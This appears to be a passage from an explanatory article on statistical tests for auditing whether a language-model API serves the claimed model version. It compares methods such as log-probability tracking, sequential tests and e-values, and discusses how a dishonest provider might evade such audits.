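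Both tests used 100 queries, but the uniformity test also used 10,000 local answers. Those extra answers were not enough by themselves. When the researchers pooled the same scores over all prompts and compared the two pools, the result for 4-bit quantisation of Gemma fell from 0.39 to 0.02. Some prompts get more surprising answers than others, and ranking each answer only against others to the same prompt removes that variation.

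With grey-box access, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compare average first-token log probabilities over ten queries to each version. Their statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two averages, over the tokens that appear:

$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_i \left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{ref}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{sus}}\right|$$

The API returns only the most likely tokens, so if a token is missing from one answer, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that answer. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

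Ten queries can be enough because the auditor sees the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from sampled answers. In the earlier example of two tied tokens at a temperature of 1, an auditor needed 86,000 answers to detect a shift of 0.02 in the score gap. That shift changes each token's log probability by about 0.01. If rounding makes the log probability vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, nine readings are enough to achieve the same error rates.

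Log probabilities also make the choice of prompt much less important. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tried 16 prompts with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens, and the longest had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the shortest. When a prompt makes one token much more likely than the others, the model outputs that token nearly every time, but the log probabilities still shift if the model changes.

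Finally, Leshin and colleagues compare first-token embeddings. For each prompt, they compute the *energy distance*,

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are embeddings from the earlier check and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one. This resembles MMD, with distances in place of similarities. They add up the energy distances for all prompts and compute a p-value by permutation.

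| Method | What it uses | What else the auditor needs | Queries to the suspect version | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text, up to 50 tokens | Reference answers | 250 | 12,500 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Text, up to 30 tokens | Local copy of the reference version | 100 | 3,000 |
| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues | Log probabilities of the first token | An API that returns them | 10 | 10 |
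| Leshin and colleagues | First token | Reference answers | 800 | Up to about 8,000 |

Newer methods detect small changes better than Model Equality Testing, the 2024 test from Gao and colleagues. On the TinyChange benchmark, even comparing accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions reached an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, though it took four times as many queries and cost more than twice as much. When the change was setting some of a model's weights to zero, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only once half the weights were zeroed. The algebra questions reached it with one weight in 16 zeroed, and log-probability tracking with one in 1,024 or fewer.

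An auditor should therefore use log probabilities if the API returns them. If it doesn't, the uniformity test is a good choice for models with public weights, and B3IT for watching an endpoint over time. Model Equality Testing is still useful for comparing two services on a particular kind of task when neither offers weights or log probabilities.

*DiFR* (2025) observes that Model Equality Testing and the uniformity test both check whether answers fit a distribution, without relying on a shared random seed. If the provider revealed the seed it uses for sampling, an auditor with a local copy of the model could try to reproduce an answer token by token. Each answer would then provide much more evidence, but this approach requires the provider's cooperation.

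### Many prompts or many repeats

An auditor with 100 queries can send one prompt 100 times, 100 prompts once, or anything in between. Suppose only 2 of 20 candidate prompts are discriminating and the auditor doesn't know which. One prompt chosen at random has a 90% chance of being neither, and repeating it won't help. Five prompts chosen at random have a 55% chance of including neither, and the auditor can then send each only 20 times.

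To see how these effects balance, suppose the reference version answers "yes" 70% of the time on every prompt, while the suspect version answers "yes" 30% of the time on the two prompts that distinguish the versions. The auditor knows the reference probabilities and reports a change if "yes" is unusually rare on any prompt. The cutoffs for "unusually rare" keep the total false-alarm rate across all prompts below 5%.

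| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Chance of missing both discriminating prompts | Chance of reporting the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 5 | 20 | 55% | 42% |
| 10 | 10 | 24% | 36% |
| 20 | 5 | 0% | 34% |

The single prompt does worst by far. Beyond five prompts, getting fewer answers to each one hurts more than the better chance of including a prompt that tells the versions apart helps. The gap between five and ten prompts means little, because the cutoffs must be whole numbers and this happens to hurt the ten-prompt test more.

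No way of splitting the budget works nearly as well as knowing which prompts to use. An auditor who already knew one of the two discriminating prompts could send it 20 times and report a change if ten or fewer answers were "yes". This test would have a power of 98% and use a fifth of the queries.

The best split also depends on how much evidence a single answer can provide. Suppose that on the two discriminating prompts, the suspect version gives an answer 30% of the time that the reference version never would, so seeing it once is enough. Using all 20 queries on one random prompt then reveals the change 10% of the time, compared with 35% when they are divided evenly among five random prompts and 51% when each of the 20 prompts is used once.

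The number of answers needed per prompt also depends on the statistic. MMD needs more than one, because it compares pairs of answers from the same version to the same prompt. The uniformity test needs only one, because the auditor can draw repeated answers from the local copy. It can also combine weak evidence from many prompts, as long as the change tends to push the ranks in the same direction. This would happen if a quantised model chose slightly more surprising words on every subject.

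Gao and colleagues found that power rose as they increased the number of prompts from 1 to 100. But they kept ten answers per prompt, so the total number of queries also grew a hundredfold, and the experiment doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of queries among prompts. The B3IT experiment that compared two ways of dividing 50 queries is better evidence on that question. Ten answers to each of five border inputs did better than 50 answers to one.

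### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

So far the auditor has fixed the number of queries in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s how to save queries by checking the evidence after each one. His *sequential probability ratio test* keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio:

$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P_{\text{sus}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

If $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate and $b$ the acceptable chance of missing a change, the auditor reports a change when the total reaches $A = \ln\frac{1-b}{\alpha}$, and reports no change when it falls to $B = \ln\frac{b}{1-\alpha}$. Otherwise, they send another query.

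With $\alpha$ = 5% and $b$ = 10%, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25. In the example where "yes" falls from 70% to 50%, every "no" adds 0.51 to the total and every "yes" subtracts 0.34. The test reports a change after six "no" answers in a row or no change after seven "yes" answers in a row, and it takes longer when the answers are mixed.

The average length of the test is the average total at the end divided by the average evidence per answer. If the version has changed, this is about

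$$\frac{(1-b)A + bB}{\text{KL}(P_{\text{sus}}, P_{\text{ref}})}$$

where KL is now the average evidence from an answer that really comes from the suspect version. This gives 27 queries in the example. If nothing has changed, the corresponding figure is 24. Both are slightly too low because the last answer usually carries the total past the limit. A test with a fixed number of queries needs about 50 for the same error rates, so stopping early saves nearly half. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with these error rates takes fewer queries on average in both cases.

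The reduction in queries is only an average, and some runs take longer than 50 queries. The auditor also has to know both distributions. If the suspect version outputs "yes" 60% of the time, the total has almost no tendency to rise or fall. The test then lasts about 38 queries on average and reports a change a little less than half the time.

### Using earlier answers to choose the next prompt

An auditor who checks the evidence after every answer can also use it to choose the next prompt. Under a rule that Herman Chernoff proposed in 1959 for choosing experiments, the auditor finds the hypothesis that best fits the answers so far, then picks the prompt expected to give the most evidence for it over the closest alternative.

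The best prompt can depend on which version is in the lead. Suppose the two versions say "no" to two prompts at these rates:

| Prompt | Reference version | Suspect version | Evidence per answer if the version has changed | Evidence per answer if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 20% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.43 |

If a change looks likely, the auditor should send prompt 1, because the suspect version may well answer "no" and the reference version hardly ever would. If a change looks unlikely, prompt 2 is better, because an unchanged model may well give an answer that a changed one hardly ever would. With the error rates used above, confirming a change takes about 6 queries with prompt 1, 13 with prompt 2 and 8 if the auditor alternates between them.

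Chernoff's rule is nearly optimal in long tests, but early on the leading hypothesis may be wrong. If several changes are possible, the rule could then choose prompts that reveal little about the one that occurred. Occasionally sending other prompts guards against this. The rule also requires the answer probabilities under each hypothesis, so it suits an auditor with a collection of labelled models better than one waiting for an unknown update.

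Before large language models were common, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) used adaptive sampling to measure changes in commercial classifiers. They found significant shifts in a third of the services they tested, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues. Adaptive sampling saves queries by using early answers to find the inputs where more answers would be most informative.

For example, suppose an update has changed the labels of 1% of easy images and 50% of hard ones, and 90% of images are easy. An auditor who chose images at random would use about nine-tenths of their queries on easy images, whose labels almost never change. If they instead send about 64% easy images and 36% hard ones, and weight the results by each group's true share, they can estimate the overall share of changed labels just as precisely with 65% fewer queries. They don't know the best proportions at first, so they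 estimate them as the answers come in. This method measures how much a model has changed, which usually takes more queries than finding out whether it has changed at all.

An auditor can choose prompts as the test proceeds without causing the false alarms that come from picking the best of 50 results, provided that the auditor chooses each prompt before seeing its answer and keeps every answer. *Label Efficient Two-Sample Test* (Li, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2021) uses this principle in a related problem. Its example is a study in which smartphone data on patients is cheap, but each brain scan that assigns a patient to one of two groups is expensive.

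The researchers first scan a random pilot batch and train a classifier to predict a patient's group from the phone data. They then scan the patients whose group the classifier predicts most confidently, and test whether the phone data differ between the groups. These patients show any real difference most clearly. If there is no difference, the classifier's confidence is unfounded, and choosing patients by it doesn't create one. The final test also includes the pilot scans.

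### Checking again and again

Unlike Wald's limits, an ordinary test does not account for constant checking. If an auditor collects answers in ten batches and, after each batch, runs a test at the 5% level on all the answers so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it rises with more frequent checks.

*E-values* solve this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. The likelihood ratio for one answer is an e-value. In the yes/no example, it is 0.71 for "yes" and 1.67 for "no", and under the reference version it averages $0.7 \times 0.71 + 0.3 \times 1.67 = 1$. The auditor multiplies the e-values from successive answers and reports a change if the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$. The chance of a false report is at most $\alpha$, no matter when the auditor stops.

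This is like betting against the claim that the model is unchanged. If the claim is true, every bet is fair at best, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. This limit holds even if the gambler uses earlier results to choose the next bet, so the auditor can also use earlier results to choose the next prompt.

The auditor doesn't need to know the suspect version's distribution, because they can replace $P_{\text{sus}}$ with any guess and the ratio will still average 1 if nothing has changed. But a bad guess reduces the test's power. If the suspect version says "yes" 60% of the time and the auditor keeps guessing 50%, the evidence hardly grows. If the auditor learns the true rate from earlier answers, the evidence grows by about 0.023 per answer on a log scale and reaches 20 after roughly 133 answers, plus however many it takes to learn the rate. The auditor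 does need to know the reference distribution well, because errors in $P_{\text{ref}}$ can make an unchanged model look suspicious.

Leshin and colleagues use e-values to monitor language models. At every check, they compute a p-value by comparing the new answers with the first set, then combine the p-values from all checks so far. When the evidence passes a threshold, they record a change and use the newest answers as the new baseline. One simple way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which gives 5 for a p-value of 1% and 0.5 for a p-value of 100%. Three checks in a row with p-values of 1% would then give e-values whose product is 125, enough to report a change at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

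Their experiments detected a small drop in temperature by accumulating evidence over 18 checks, a total of 14,400 queries, presumably because no single check was conclusive. But the p-values are not independent, because all the checks use the same baseline. If the baseline answers happen to be unusual, every later p-value will tend to be low, and multiplying the e-values will exaggerate the evidence. Five short experiments produced no false alarms, but this is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare over months of monitoring.

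An auditor can also keep each check separate and make its threshold stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly checks below 5%, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.0006%. Reaching 90% power at that rate takes only about 3.8 times as many answers as at a 5% rate. But a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a credible p-value below about 0.1%, so the auditor would need at least 175,000 shuffles.

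Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a simpler rule for their 189 endpoints. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 answers with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule should produce few false alarms, but it loses much of the sensitivity the method showed on TinyChange. It could also miss a gradual change, because each day's answers would look much like those of the day before.

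### Pilot queries and the total cost

The auditor pays for pilot queries once but for test queries at every check. If choosing prompts takes $C$ pilot queries and reduces each check from $n_{\text{random}}$ queries to $n_{\text{chosen}}$, it saves queries overall when the number of checks exceeds

$$\frac{C}{n_{\text{random}} - n_{\text{chosen}}}$$

Suppose an auditor uses 5,000 pilot queries to find prompts that cut each check from 250 queries to 50. Each check then saves 200 queries, so the auditor makes up for the pilot after 25 checks. That takes about a day with hourly checks and more than two years with monthly ones. Someone who plans a single audit would do better to use ordinary prompts and put all their queries into the test. If the auditor has to find new prompts each time the model changes, they need to save as many queries as the pilot used before the next change.

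Reference answers also cost money unless the auditor has the weights. For a closed model, an auditor comparing a reseller with the official API has to query both, but one monitoring a single endpoint can reuse the first set of reference answers. If reference answers are cheap, collecting more of them can raise power slightly, as Gao and colleagues found when they increased their reference sample from 250 to as many as 10,000 answers while keeping the suspect version's sample at 250.

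A single audit is cheap enough for most users. An audit of the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the task. Frequent monitoring costs more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that Daily-bench, which ran a set of benchmarks on five language models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

### Measuring ordinary variation

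All these false-alarm rates depend on knowing how much an unchanged version's outputs vary. An auditor who runs the reference version alone on an idle machine will underestimate this variation, because batching on a busy server adds more.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues simulated a busy server to measure the variation. They shuffled 16 test prompts with 48 prompts from real conversations, processed them together, and recorded the log probabilities of each first token. They repeated this until they had 10,000 results per prompt. Then they ran the test 1,000 times, each time comparing two sets of results drawn from the same unchanged model. A threshold that only 5% of the resulting test statistics exceed gives a 5% false-alarm rate under those conditions.

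But the provider's hardware may differ from the auditor's. Zhu and colleagues compared three models running on one type of graphics card with the same models on another. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the uniformity test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and MMD in 8% to 14%. To avoid accusing a provider merely for using different hardware, an auditor should set the threshold using several kinds of legitimate equipment.

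Gao and colleagues allowed for some of this by accepting the model in either 32-bit or 16-bit number format as genuine. They reported a difference only if the answers failed the test against both. This doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but it reduces power.

A trivial formatting difference can also look like a change. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, MMD reported a difference in every trial, while the uniformity test did so in only 19%. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once they restored the space, MMD reported a difference in 21% of trials.

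The auditor's own setup can cause a similar problem. The standard template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date into every prompt, but the services that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024 did not use it. The researchers noticed because the services reported different input token counts from their local copy. Comparing these counts takes no extra queries, and any auditor with a local copy should do it before looking for differences in the answers.

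### Prompts that a provider can recognise

If a dishonest provider recognises a fixed set of prompts and sends them to the genuine model, the auditor sees only genuine answers. More queries don't help in that case, because the test's power is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

The provider can also make detection harder without recognising the auditor's queries, by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Suppose the original model says "yes" 70% of the time and the cheaper one 50%. If the provider uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, the overall rate falls only to 68%. An auditor who could detect a complete swap with about 50 queries would need about 4,500 to detect this partial one. When the difference in frequencies is small, halving the share of substituted answers quadruples the number of queries needed.

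Zhu and colleagues try to keep providers from recognizing their test by making it look like ordinary use. They take prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and send each one only once. Without repeats or unusual wording, these queries are hard for a provider to tell from those of other customers. The researchers have not tested this against a provider who knows the method and might, for example, route prompts likely to produce revealing answers to the genuine model.

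Natural prompts may be less sensitive than border inputs or computed ones, but the auditor can still choose their subject. For 4-bit quantisation of Gemma, the uniformity test's average power was 0.39 with ordinary conversation, 0.30 with mathematics problems and 0.14 with programming tasks. For 8-bit quantisation of Llama, mathematics was best, at 0.25, compared with 0.13 for conversation. An auditor could use pilot queries to find a subject that gives high power, then draw new prompts on it for every audit so the provider never sees the same prompt twice.

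Changing prompts is easy when the reference version is still available. An auditor watching one endpoint over time can't ask the old version new questions, so they have to collect reference answers for a large stock of prompts at the start, then use a few prompts at each check and retire them. With 50 reference answers per prompt and five new prompts a day, a year's supply takes 91,250 queries, compared with 250 for five prompts reused every day. Log-probability tracking, with ten reference answers per prompt, would reduce the year's supply to 18,250 queries. Almost any short prompt works about equally well with this method, so the auditor wouldn't have to search for good ones.
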